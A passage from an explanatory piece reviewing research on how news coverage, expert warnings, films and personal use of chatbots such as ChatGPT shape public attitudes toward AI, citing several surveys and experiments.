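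News is probably the strongest everyday influence, but it doesn't always push people in the same direction. Brewer and colleagues found that following the news was associated with growing support for AI in 2020, when 55 percent of the coverage they examined presented AI as progress and 33 percent presented it as a danger. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a later study that found newspaper headlines were more negative after ChatGPT's release than before. If the link that Brewer and colleagues found was causal, following the news may now be making people more wary.

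Expert warnings mostly reach people through the news too. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give direct evidence that such warnings can raise concern about catastrophe, which no one has shown for a film about AI. But experts don't all sound alarmed. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate scenarios from a list of 71, including one in which "AI considers humans as a threat". Overall, the experts thought the developments on the list were more likely than the public did, but saw less risk and more benefit in them. This difference doesn't show that films have made the public more fearful, because the experts have presumably watched the same films, and their careers in AI give them a separate reason to be optimistic.

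Personal experience has grown more than any other source of people's ideas about AI since 2019. That year, 13 percent of Kelley and colleagues' respondents named it as a source. Brief experience doesn't seem to change much, though. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues ran an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many had never used a chatbot (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*). A short conversation with a chatbot affected participants' feelings about that chatbot but not about AI in general.

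Longer use of AI may change people's views more. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed half of their students before ChatGPT was released and half afterwards. The earlier students often had only films to go on, and several said the only AI they had used was an assistant like Siri, which they didn't count. Many of the later students had used ChatGPT or an image generator. They relied less on science fiction and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought that using real AI had shown how exaggerated the films were, while others thought that if a chatbot could already talk this well, the films might be partly right.
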